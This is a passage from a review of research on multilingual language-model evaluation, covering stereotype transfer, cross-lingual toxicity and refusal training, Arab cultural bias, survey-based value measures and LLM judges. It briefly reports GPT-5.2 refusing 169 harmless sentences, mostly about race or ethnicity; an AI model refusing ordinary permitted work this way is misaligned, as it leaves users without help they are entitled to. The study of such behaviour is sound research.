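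Refusals may explain much of GPT-5.2's 12-point rise for race and ethnicity in Swahili, which looks like the most worrying result. The model refused to complete 169 harmless English sentences, 104 of them about race or ethnicity, but no Swahili ones. The published statistics imply about 600 prompts on race or ethnicity in each language. If the judge marked every refusal as free of stereotypes, leaving the refusals out would raise the English rate to about 47% and shrink the gap to about 4 points. GPT-5.2 may therefore be only slightly more biased in Swahili than in English.

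Zhang and colleagues also found that the English and Swahili completions meant roughly the same thing less than half the time, and they conclude that bias "transforms rather than transfers". For a successful man, Gemini wrote in both languages that people would think he was clever. For a successful woman, it wrote "bossy or difficult" in English, but in Swahili it wrote that perhaps she had been lucky or had help.

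The overall figure is hard to interpret. Two English wordings of the same prompt would also sometimes produce different endings, so Swahili can't be responsible for all of the difference. The Swahili prompts came from Google Translate, and native speakers found systematic errors in them. Zhang and colleagues argue that prompts close to English should make the answers more alike, so the true difference is larger. But a mistranslated description can also increase the difference by leading a model to write about something else. The judge was also less accurate in Swahili than in English (82% against 90%) on a separate task, identifying signs of stress in social media posts.

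### Copied, changed or native?

The remark about the lucky woman could have three origins. The model may have learned from English that people resent successful women and expressed this differently in Swahili. It may have copied a line that is also common in English. Or it may have learned the idea from Swahili text, in which case nothing carried over from English. Comparing the two outputs can't show which origin is correct without some knowledge of what English and Swahili speakers say about successful women.

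Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, built this into their design. They asked people in the United States, Russia, China and India how their society sees 30 groups, such as immigrants, housewives and feminists, on scales such as poor to wealthy or cold to warm. They then measured how strongly models linked the same groups and traits in English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5, for example, had to choose between two traits as the theme of a story about a group. For each language, they fitted this equation:

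- *M* = α₁*H*(English) + α₂*H*(Russian) + α₃*H*(Chinese) + α₄*H*(Hindi) + β*L* + *c*

*M* is the model's association between a group and a trait, and each *H* is the survey result from one country. *L* is the association in a small model trained only on the target language, and represents what a model would learn without other languages. If the American survey still helps predict the model's Hindi associations, stereotypes may have leaked from English.

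Cao and colleagues found seven significant cases of stereotypes carrying over from one language to another in GPT-3.5. English stereotypes appeared in all three other languages, but Russian and Indian stereotypes also appeared in English. Associations from a model trained only on the target language had a stronger effect than the stereotypes surveyed in any other language, so the target language's own text seems to matter more than what carries over.

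The evidence is clearer for individual groups. Chinese respondents viewed immigrants quite favourably, but in Chinese GPT-3.5 associated them with traits such as "threatening" and "dishonest", as people in Russia and the United States more often do. None of the 34 American respondents chose to rate VDV soldiers, a Russian military unit, as a group they knew, yet the model described them in English much as Russians do. A stereotype that few of a language's speakers hold is the most likely to have come from another language. The stereotype of VDV soldiers came from Russian, so the source doesn't have to be the dominant language.

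The evidence is still correlational. The small monolingual models are versions of BERT and a poor guide to what GPT-3.5 would have learned from Hindi text alone. Some of the stereotypes counted as American in the equation could be Indian ones that the small model missed. Only 151 respondents passed the quality checks. About 39% of the Russian, Chinese and Indian respondents used American social media, so American stereotypes may have influenced them before influencing the model.

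Other evidence suggests that many stereotypes don't carry over in translation. Reaj, Das Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali*, translated 100 sexist sentences from an English collection and 100 from a Chinese one. Only 24% of the English sentences and 33% of the Chinese ones were still biased and made sense in Bangladesh. One person judged the translations, and a results table in the paper gives slightly different figures and sample sizes. Even so, a test made of translated English stereotypes probably misses much of the bias that Bengali readers would recognise, so a low score on it would not show that a model is unbiased in Bengali.

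Locally written tests avoid this problem but make languages harder to compare. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) built 12,000 test items from Reddit posts originally written in English, Spanish, French or German. The posts preserve local wording and references, but they differ in content as well as language, so the paper says its comparisons can't isolate the effect of language. *StereoTales* (2026) had 23 models write whole stories in ten languages, using prompts that people translated and adapted by hand. This is closer to ordinary use, but all 247 people who rated the resulting associations were in the UK, so their ratings can't show what readers elsewhere would find offensive.

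If a model stored a stereotype once and used it in every language, switching off the relevant part should have a similar effect in each language. Tumurchuluun and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 by finding internal features that responded differently to stereotyped answers, switching them off one at a time, and measuring the effect on *SHADES* sentences in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6% to 18% of the features they tested had similar effects across the languages, and none had similar effects across different kinds of stereotype. Switching off some features increased the measured bias.

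This is evidence against simple copying from English, but it doesn't show where the stereotypes came from, because a model can learn a stereotype from English text and still use different features to express it in Dutch. The results also varied with the tool used to find the features, and two of the four tools had been trained only on English.

The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model on the same Swahili text, remove a particular stereotype from one copy's English text, and compare what both write in Swahili. If the stereotype disappeared from that copy's Swahili, it had come from English, and if it stayed unchanged, it had come from the Swahili text. If it remained in a different form, English had influenced it but was not its only source. The experiment that removed facts from a model's Persian training text used much the same method, so this test is practical, at least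 for small models. It could also show where the tendency to favour Western names and customs comes from.

### Does English safety training reduce toxic text elsewhere?

Developers try to train harmful behaviour out of their models, mostly in English. Whether that training protects people who use other languages depends partly on zero-shot transfer, and the evidence is encouraging for toxic language, such as insults and threats.

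Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation, to make the harmless one more probable. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages, collected 25 short continuations of each, and rated them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

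| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, but their size may not be the reason. Li and colleagues adjusted all the parameters in the two smaller models but, to save computing power, fewer than 2% of those in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

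They also found out why English examples were enough. They used English text to identify 36 neurons in mGPT, out of 196,608, that contributed to toxic output. Many of these raised the probability of related words in several languages. After training, the neurons were less active in all 17 languages. Turning them down by hand, without any training, reduced average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032 on the scorer's scale of 0 to 1. Unlike most of the features that Tumurchuluun and colleagues tested, these neurons had much the same effect in every language. Insults and obscenities may carry over between languages more easily than stereotypes do.

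After the training, mGPT's continuations were less predictable as measured by another model, a sign of lower fluency, and Aya-23's became more repetitive. Training models to refuse harmful requests using only English examples can also cause language confusion, as it did in the smaller of two Llama models.

The benefit was also uneven, and was smallest in languages such as Hindi, Korean and Czech, for which mGPT had relatively little training text. Li and colleagues found that toxicity fell more in languages where the model's internal states could better match sentences with their English translations (a correlation of 0.73). This suggests that the training should help least in low-resource languages, but they couldn't check because the toxicity scorer doesn't cover such languages. They also didn't examine insults specific to one culture.

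### Signs of refusal in four African languages

Besides avoiding abusive language, a safe model has to recognise when a request could lead to harm, for instance when someone asks about a dangerous treatment for a sick child. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They examined the internal states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rather than their answers.

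They first averaged a model's internal state over harmful English requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The result, *r*(English), is a direction that earlier research had linked to refusing. They calculated the same difference, *r*(target), for each African language, and measured how much of the English signal it contained:

- retained signal = 100 × [*r*(English) · *r*(target)] / [*r*(English) · *r*(English)]

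A value of 100% would mean that harmful requests move the model's state just as far in the English direction as they do in English. At 0% they don't move it in that direction at all, and a negative value means that they move it the other way. These are the results for direct translations, at layer 16:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
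| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and six are negative. Swahili in Llama is the exception, but the other two models show no such effect, so Swahili isn't simply an easier case. Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite the requests to suit local ways of speaking. The results were similar, so unnatural translations probably don't explain the weak signal.

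A weak signal doesn't necessarily mean that a model will give a harmful answer. The model could detect a dangerous request in Hausa in a way that the English direction doesn't capture, or process the request so poorly that its answer is useless. The table includes no high-resource language such as French to show what good transfer looks like on this measure. Much larger commercial models may behave differently.

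The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues measured what models wrote in languages with a fair amount of training text, while Oppong and colleagues measured an internal sign of refusal in languages with very little. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training models in English to refuse harmful requests carried over poorly, even to Chinese. Testing a model's safety in English and a few European languages therefore gives a developer little basis for assuming that it will answer a medical question in Hausa as safely.

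Poor transfer can sometimes help users, though. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused harmless sentences, most of them about race or ethnicity, but Swahili speakers didn't have this problem.

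## Whose culture appears in the answer?

A language model can write text that is fair to every group but reflects the wrong culture. Given an Arabic sentence about having a drink after prayers, models have suggested alcohol, although in most of the Arab world the phrase would mean coffee or tea. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called CAMeL to measure how often this happens.

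CAMeL has 628 Arabic prompts taken from Twitter posts, each with one word or name blanked out, and about 20,000 possible fillings, such as personal names, dishes, drinks and cities. Each filling is labelled as Arab or Western, and the labels come from native speakers or a database. In 250 of the prompts, the context is plainly Arab. In one, the writer praises their own Arab cooking and adds, "today I made ___". The other 378 prompts would suit either culture.

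The cultural bias score compares every Arab filling with every Western one of the same kind:

- score = pairs in which the Western word is more probable / all pairs

Suppose the test for the cooking prompt used only two dishes from each culture. A model gives the Arab dishes maqluba and kabsa probabilities of 4% and 1%, and the Western dishes lasagne and pancakes 2% and 0.5%. The Western dish is more probable in only one of the four pairs, lasagne and kabsa, so the score is 25%. The real test draws 50 words from each culture, which makes 2,500 pairs per prompt.

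For a plainly Arab sentence, the score should be close to 0%. Naous and colleagues found averages of roughly 40% to 60%, about the same as for the neutral prompts, and describe this as a preference for Western words. But a model with no leaning would score 50%, so the result is better evidence that the models ignored the Arab context than that they strongly favoured the West. The score also doesn't show what a model would write. In the example above, the model scores 25% but would usually get the sentence right, because maqluba is the most probable dish.

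Models trained only on Arabic also had high scores, although most multilingual models scored higher. To test whether the Arabic text itself was responsible, Naous and colleagues trained simple models, which only count sequences of up to four words, on six Arabic collections. Arabic Wikipedia produced the most Western-leaning model, largely because many of its articles are about Western subjects. International news and web pages came next, and local news and tweets produced the least Western-leaning models. Western content can therefore reach a model through Arabic text, some of which was probably translated from English.

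### Stories about Arab and Western characters

Naous and colleagues also prompted models in Arabic to write stories about characters with Arab or Western names, then compared the adjectives in the two sets. "Poor" was more typical of the Arab stories in every model they analysed, and "wealthy" was more typical of the Western ones. The Arab stories also used more words for traditionalism, while the Western stories more often described characters as likeable or of high status. When the researchers read the stories, they found many Arab characters "born into a poor and modest family".

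This is more direct evidence than the fill-in-the-blank results because the models wrote the text themselves. But the researchers picked out only those of each group's 50 most typical adjectives that matched known stereotypes, so the results don't show how common such words are in the stories as a whole. They also don't show that the pattern came from English. It could have come from Arabic text, since stories by Arab writers may often begin with a poor family, and Western names may appear in Arabic mainly in news and translated fiction.

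### The same test in English

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) tested how models handle Arab culture using CAMeL-2, which has 58,086 names and words and 367 contexts, all in both Arabic and English. The cultural bias score was lower in English for nearly every kind of word, and fell to between 15% and 30% for names and places. Food and drink were the exception, with high scores in both languages. The generally lower scores in English suggest that the bias in Arabic doesn't come only from models knowing too little about Arab culture after learning mostly from English, since they would then do no better in English.

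A second task was to read a short text and pick out the dish, place or person it mentions. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B did so correctly.

| | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
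| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |

The contrast is partly a ceiling effect, since a gap can't be large when nearly every answer is right. English also capitalizes the names of people and places, while Arabic has no capital letters. But the same model missed one Arab place in five in Arabic and almost none in English, so its errors in Arabic can hardly be due to a lack of information about the places.

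Naous and Xu propose three connected causes. The first is that many Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube" (another spelling of maqluba) also means "flipped", and the name of one town also means "proposed". Western names rarely have this problem because Arabic spells them by sound, though "Yvonne" is spelled the same as "iPhone".

Models were most accurate on names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large web collection, and less accurate on those that appeared more than a million times, many of which were also everyday words. For frequent Arab place names with a second meaning, even models with 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy. For those without a second meaning, most models were close to 90%, about the same as for Western places. Accuracy also varied by country, and was highest where few place names were Arabic words, as in the Comoros,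 where most come from Comorian.

The second cause is overlap with other languages written in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane, for instance, looks like the Farsi word for "weight". The more often an Arab name appeared in text in these languages, the worse models generally did with it. The effect was weaker for personal names, probably because they are names in those languages too.

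The third is tokenisation, which turns frequent words into single tokens. A town and an adjective with the same spelling then share a token, and the model can distinguish them only by context. Models did worst on Arab places that were a single token, and better on those split into several. They also did worse on single-token names when their Arabic vocabulary was very large. Extra tokens make a language take more computation to process, but here they seem to help. The evidence on vocabulary size is weaker because the models also differed in many other ways.

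Tokenisation may distort the cultural bias score. For a word of several tokens, the score averages over the tokens, and later ones are usually easy to predict from the first. If tokenisers split Western names written in Arabic letters more often than common Arabic words, those names would gain an advantage unrelated to culture.

These findings complicate the idea that English data causes the Western bias. A model can learn about an Arab town from English text and still fail to recognise it in Arabic, so English data helps with Arab culture here, and removing it might make the results worse. Some of the apparent Western bias comes from difficulty in reading ambiguous Arabic words. But this doesn't explain the high scores for food and drink in English, and Naous and Xu did not study why stories portray Arab characters as poor.

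### Asking models about their values

To study cultural values, researchers usually give models a questionnaire designed for people and compare the answers with those from national surveys. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers the most languages of any such comparison in this report. It uses 24 questions by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, which place a country on six scales, such as how far people accept hierarchy. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, had to answer as "an average person" from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages.

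The answers for all countries fell close together, near the middle of each scale. This flatters countries that are near the middle in reality, and on plain distance from the human scores India came first. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore used a different measure:

- deviation ratio = distance of the country's real scores from the global average / distance of the model's scores from the country's real scores

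If Americans are 20 points from the global average and the model's portrayal of them is 10 points from real Americans, the ratio of the first distance to the second is 2. The United States scored 1.99, far above Germany (1.13) and Japan (1.03). China scored 0.87, Tanzania 0.69 and Bangladesh 0.59.

A model that gave the global average for every country would score 1, because the two distances would be the same. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so for most countries the models' answers when role-playing a local were further from the truth than the global average. The United States was the only country for which role-play clearly worked.

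Sukiennik and colleagues link this to the amount of web text in each country's language, but the United States is so far from the other countries on both measures that it accounts for most of the correlation. The models are also old, with the newest from 2024. Role-play tests whether a model can imitate people of a given nationality, not which values it shows when no nationality is mentioned.

A model's country of origin mattered less than one might expect. Chinese models matched the United States better than they matched China, and better than American models did. An earlier comparison, *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), also found that both countries' models differed from their own people on every scale. But *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), which used statements from debates instead of a questionnaire and tested each model in its home language,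 found that Chinese models taken together did reflect Chinese values. Among them, Qwen was close to China on every scale, while DeepSeek looked more American on hierarchy.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) also found English the better language for an Arab subject. The study gave Hofstede's questions to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, and had it answer as 12 Saudis and 12 matching Americans. Along the direction in which the two countries differ, the gap between its Saudi and American answers was 87% of the real gap in English and 62% in Arabic. Most of the shortfall in Arabic was associated with the language of the questions rather than the language of the persona's description. Neither language gave a good overall match, mainly because the model reversed the difference in long-term orientation.

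### How much the wording changes the answer

A survey score is informative only if it stays about the same when the same question is presented differently. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions, changing only the order of the options or whether the model had to answer with a number or in words. The answers, scored from 0 to 1, often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their human data. They also found that a model's similarity to a country on some scales poorly predicted its similarity on others.

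The method used to choose a model's words also affects whose answers it resembles. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models questions from the World Values Survey and measured the mean squared difference between their answers and people's. Between countries, this difference ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). A Mistral model that reasoned before answering differed from Americans by 0.022 when it sampled its words at random, as chatbots usually do, and by 0.188 when it always chose the most probable word. The first difference is similar to that between two Western countries, while the second is more than twice that between Germany and Iran.

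Even the closer match was partly superficial. People who hold one opinion tend to hold certain others, and Libovický compared these patterns too. In the Mistral setting with the best average agreement, the answers were linked much more rigidly than people's are, and their pattern was further from the American one than those of any two human populations he compared were from each other.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to separate noise from culture. They asked 12 models ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a map with two axes, from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. For each model and question, they calculated:

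- noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio was above 1. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. Another model hardly moved.

The "signal" in this ratio is the difference between models, so a high value means that the answers don't clearly distinguish the models. That would also happen if all the models leaned the same way, and every model that answered enough questions to appear on the map was indeed in the self-expression half, where Western countries cluster. The general lean to the West is therefore fairly secure, but a claim that a particular model is closer to, say, Sweden than to Canada usually isn't.

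### Do the answers predict what models write?

A stable questionnaire score could still be a poor guide to ordinary replies. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), concludes that the values models show on questionnaires often differ from those in open-ended conversations. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tests this and finds that questionnaires give a misleading picture. It compares models' results on four questionnaires with the probabilities they assign to different replies to 104 real requests from chat logs and advice columns. Earlier research had established which values each reply expresses. This test is closer to everyday use than a questionnaire is, although the models didn't write the replies.

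The broad lean does show up in generated replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and had models respond in the main language of each. People within every country disagreed widely, but the models' responses mostly expressed secular values and self-expression. Hindi was the exception, with some models giving more traditional responses. The same model may therefore express different values when a user changes language, and the change isn't always towards the dominant language's culture.

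Questionnaires are an imperfect guide even to people's values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to answer questionnaires and give their priorities in concrete situations, for example within the family. The questionnaire answers only weakly predicted those priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another for the same person. So a model trained to match a national survey might still give advice that few people in that country would want. Models asked to imitate these communities also showed less variety than the real participants and reflected some subgroups more than others.

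### Does better command of a language bring better cultural fit?

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether the problem disappears as models learn more languages well. They used Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, with three Gemma models of increasing size and three successive OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o. They prompted each model to imagine surveying ten people on a topic and to write their responses, rather than asking for its own opinion. The prompt named no country, so only the language hinted at one. Another model counted the responses for and against, and the researchers correlated the results with real surveys.

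In the Gemma family, models with better language skills also matched the culture better in all four languages. In the OpenAI family, this held only for English, with no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese and a negative one in Dutch. The highest correlation with any population was only about 0.4.

Closeness to American values also varied by language. Five of the six models matched Americans better than Dutch people when writing Dutch. Three matched Americans better than Danes when writing Danish, and none showed this pattern in Portuguese. Dutch and Danish are more closely related to English than Portuguese is, but three languages are too few to tell whether that matters.

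Models that gave consistent answers showed better cultural fit, and consistency predicted fit more strongly than language skill did. Some of this effect is statistical, since random variation lowers any correlation. With only three models per family, the study can't establish a general rule, but it is enough to reject the assumption that fluency automatically brings cultural fit. CAMeL-2 also supports rejecting it, because the models it tested handled Arab culture best in a language that most Arabs don't speak at home.

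### Cultural bias in translations

*Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reported 1,902 cases of bias in translations by open models, even though translating a text should leave less room for a model's own assumptions than writing a story. It classed 798 of the cases as cultural and 744 as sociocultural, together 81% of the total.

These figures depend on an automatic detector that compares each translation with a human one. It flags a translation if two things are true:

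- The translation contains a new name of a sensitive kind, or one of the two versions contains a listed keyword that the other lacks.
- The overall similarity of the two versions is below 0.75 on a scale where 1 means the same.

The detector's keywords for cultural bias include "rice", "tea", "curry" and "yoga", and it counts any new place name as sociocultural. A model that leaves out a mention of tea could therefore be flagged for cultural bias. In one case, a model translated an Estonian sentence about wanting to win at everything and then offered to translate more Estonian phrases, and the detector recorded a sociocultural bias.

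To check the detector, Sayeedi and colleagues had people judge 1,439 translations, including 1,145 that it had flagged as biased. People found bias in only 313 (27%) of the flagged translations. An LLM judge confirmed 49% of all flagged cases, but people agreed with only 35% of the confirmed cases they reviewed.

The true share is probably lower than 27%, because cases that the LLM judge had confirmed were overrepresented in the sample. People found bias in 299 of 851 confirmed cases and in 14 of 294 unconfirmed ones. Applying these rates to all 928 confirmed and 974 unconfirmed cases gives about 370 cases of bias, or roughly one in five. The published totals are not enough to work out how many of those would be cultural.

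The detector also flags poor translations as biased, since a bad translation is less similar to the human version and more likely to lose or gain a keyword. Translations from Gujarati had 220 flags and those from German had 46, as one would expect if models simply translate Gujarati less well. Some of the confirmed cases are real changes of culture or religion, such as a Russian church that became a temple. But the study looked for bias only in translations into English, and English assumptions would do the most harm when English text is translated into Gujarati.

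## Can automatic judges be trusted in languages they know poorly?

A Yoruba summary can't be checked against a single correct answer, because two people who summarise the same article will pick different facts and words, and both summaries can be good. A developer with thousands of summaries to test therefore needs either many Yoruba readers or software that can judge the summaries in their place. *MUG-Eval* (2025) points out that low-resource languages often lack the human-written texts and language tools that such software relies on.

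### Counting shared words and letters

The oldest methods compare the model's text with a reference, which is a version written by a person. They differ in what they count:

- BLEU counts how many of the model's words, and of its sequences of up to four words, appear in the reference. It also lowers the score of texts that are too short.
- ROUGE usually works the other way round and counts how much of the reference appears in the model's text.
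- chrF counts short runs of characters instead of words, in both directions.

Suppose the reference is "The minister rejected the plan", and two models write the sentences below.

| Model's sentence | Its words found in the reference | Its word pairs found in the reference | Reference words it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister welcomed the plan | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| The minister turned down the proposal | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

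The false sentence scores higher on every measure because it changes only one word, while the good paraphrase changes several. Extra references would help, but someone has to write them.

Languages whose words take many forms are also harder to score automatically. Finnish uses endings where English uses words like "to" and "from", so "Thaimaahan" means "to Thailand" and "Thaimaasta" means "from Thailand". A metric that counts matching whole words scores a wrong ending no better than an unrelated word. chrF gives partial credit for matching runs of letters, but it can score the worse answer higher. For example, *M-GATE* includes "Thaimaaseen", a faulty form of "to Thailand". Five of its nine three-letter runs occur in the correct "Thaimaahan", compared with five of the eight in "Thaimaasta". By this measure, the word with the opposite meaning scores higher than the one with the faulty ending.

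### Using a model as the judge

An LLM judge doesn't need a reference, and it can accept "turned down" for "rejected", which an overlap count can't. Its prompt typically describes a role, a list of criteria and a format for the answer. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had judges score summaries from 1 to 5 on clarity, support in the article for every claim, coverage of the main points and conciseness, and then give an overall score.

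Using language models as judges became popular after a 2023 study in English found that GPT-4's judgments matched people's more than 80% of the time. The same study found that the order of the answers affected the judgments, and that the models tended to favor longer answers and answers they had generated themselves.

Using one language model to judge another's Yoruba summaries risks being circular. The judge must be good enough at Yoruba to detect mistakes, but it was probably trained on much the same web text as the model it is grading. If both models learned the same wrong construction, the judge will accept it. A high score could then mean either that the summary is good or that the judge is no better at Yoruba than the model that wrote it.

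*M-GATE* shows that models often accept bad grammar. Linguists wrote sentences with and without errors in each of 30 languages, and models had to say which were faulty. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers, the best model scored only 0.36, or about 68% of the sentences right, and the models' mistakes leaned towards accepting faulty sentences. This result exaggerates the problem, because the linguists deliberately kept sentences that fooled at least two of five test models. On ordinary sentences, models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. Even so, a judge with this weakness is misleading because it makes poor text look acceptable.

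A comparison with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, points the same way. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found these correlations between the scores of LLM judges and those of native speakers:

| Quality | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.46 |
| Coherence | 0.33 |
| Correctness of the language | 0.16 |

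The last figure is not distinguishable from zero. The judges also gave less extreme scores than native speakers did. Their averages for the different models ranged from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with 1.16 to 3.82. On the language criterion, the judges ranked a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, above a much newer Russian model that native speakers preferred.

Samuel and colleagues' Norwegian experiment doesn't contradict this. A judge with poor Norwegian helped to train a fluent model, but the judge graded content, and the fluency came from elsewhere.

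### The same answer in different languages

A judge's verdict should depend on what an answer says, whatever language it is in. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether five models meet this standard across five tasks and 25 languages. They showed each judge the reference answers, with the same content in every language, so the right verdict was always "correct".

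They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

- κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*A* is how often the verdicts in two languages agree, and *E* is how often they would agree if the judge gave the same mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fu and Liu put the average at about 0.3, but the results in their main table average 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. On maths answers, one judge's kappa between Telugu and English was as low as 0.002.

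These numbers look dismal, but kappa is a poor guide when nearly every verdict is the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to questions about a passage. Its *E* is therefore 0.977² + 0.023², or 0.955, and a handful of stray rejections is enough to pull kappa towards zero. Mehrabi and colleagues warn about this effect in their own data. Working backwards from the published figures gives the actual agreement:

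| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | about 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | about 79% |
| Llama 3.3, summaries | 59.8% | 0.23 | about 63% |
| GPT-3.5, summaries | 56.1% | 0.17 | about 59% |

The inconsistency is real for summaries. Given the same summary in two languages, GPT-3.5 reached opposite verdicts about 41% of the time. Even GPT-4o, which had the highest kappa in the study, did so about 21% of the time. On questions about a passage, GPT-3.5's verdicts agreed almost completely despite its low kappa.

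All five judges are now out of date, and newer ones may be more consistent. The test also contained no bad answers, so it measures how often judges reject good text but not how often they miss errors.

Neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably improved consistency. Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdict did help, and a majority vote among three open models usually helped too. The vote had a kappa of 0.42 on summaries, higher than any of the three models alone, but it did worse than the best of them on maths. A vote can cancel out individual mistakes, but it can't correct a wrong construction if all three models learned it.

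A consistent judge may also still disagree with people. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) compared four judges with the votes of chatbot users in 18 languages other than English. On a scale similar to kappa, average agreement was only 0.20 to 0.28, and the best judge differed from language to language. Some of the disagreement comes from the users, who declared a tie in 27% to 43% of comparisons, depending on the language.

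### How often researchers check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed how researchers use these judges. Its keyword search of a large archive of language-technology papers found 650 that mention LLM judges. Only 49 of them also mention multilingual or low-resource work, and 33 of those used a model to grade text.

Of the 33 papers, 26 used a GPT model as a judge. Fifteen, a little under half, relied on a single family of models, although the review's abstract describes reliance on a single judge as widespread. The only sub-Saharan African languages covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, and no paper covered an indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific islands.

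Most of the papers (23) checked their judge against human ratings or known answers in at least one language, but the choice of language was often a problem. One team built a judge for five languages and compared it with human raters only in English, where it was least likely to fail. Eight papers did not check their judge, and three of these graded text in low-resource languages. One used three commercial models to score answers in Yoruba, with no human ratings for comparison.

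### The prompt and the judge

A developer might try to fix a weak judge by changing its instructions. Mehrabi and colleagues tried nine ways of prompting four open models in 27 languages and collected more than a million scores. Most of the scored texts were human-written references, as in Fu and Liu's study.

Writing the instructions in the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on the five-point scale and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32. On identical Yoruba texts, Gemma's score rose by 0.76 and Aya's fell by 2.16. A developer who switched to Yoruba instructions could conclude that a summariser was better or much worse, depending only on the judge.

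Two details complicate the contrast. With the plainest English prompt, Gemma scored human-written answers to questions unusually low, at an average of 2.29 out of 5, so part of its rise is a return to normal. Native speakers also checked the translated instructions in only some languages, and a clumsy Yoruba translation may have affected Aya's scores. Neither detail explains why the same prompt moved the two judges' scores in opposite directions.

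Measured against human ratings of some 12,500 translations involving African languages, Gemma gained from instructions in the target language. Its correlation with people was 0.46, the highest of any judge and prompt that the study highlights, while Aya's with the same kind of instructions was 0.22, the lowest. Working through English does not necessarily make a judge more reliable, since asking it to translate the text into English before grading usually gave worse agreement with people than giving it the role of a professional translator. Judges of round-trip translations avoid the problem only because they never have to read the Yoruba text.

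For summaries, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variation in scores and the prompting method for 6%. A study that uses only one judge therefore partly measures that judge. Nobody compared these summary scores with human ratings outside English, so they can't show which judge to trust for Yoruba.

### How many outputs are enough?

Even a perfect judge gives an uncertain result, because it sees only a sample of what a model might write. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen outputs passes, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

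- margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 200 outputs and a pass rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 5.5 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many outputs.

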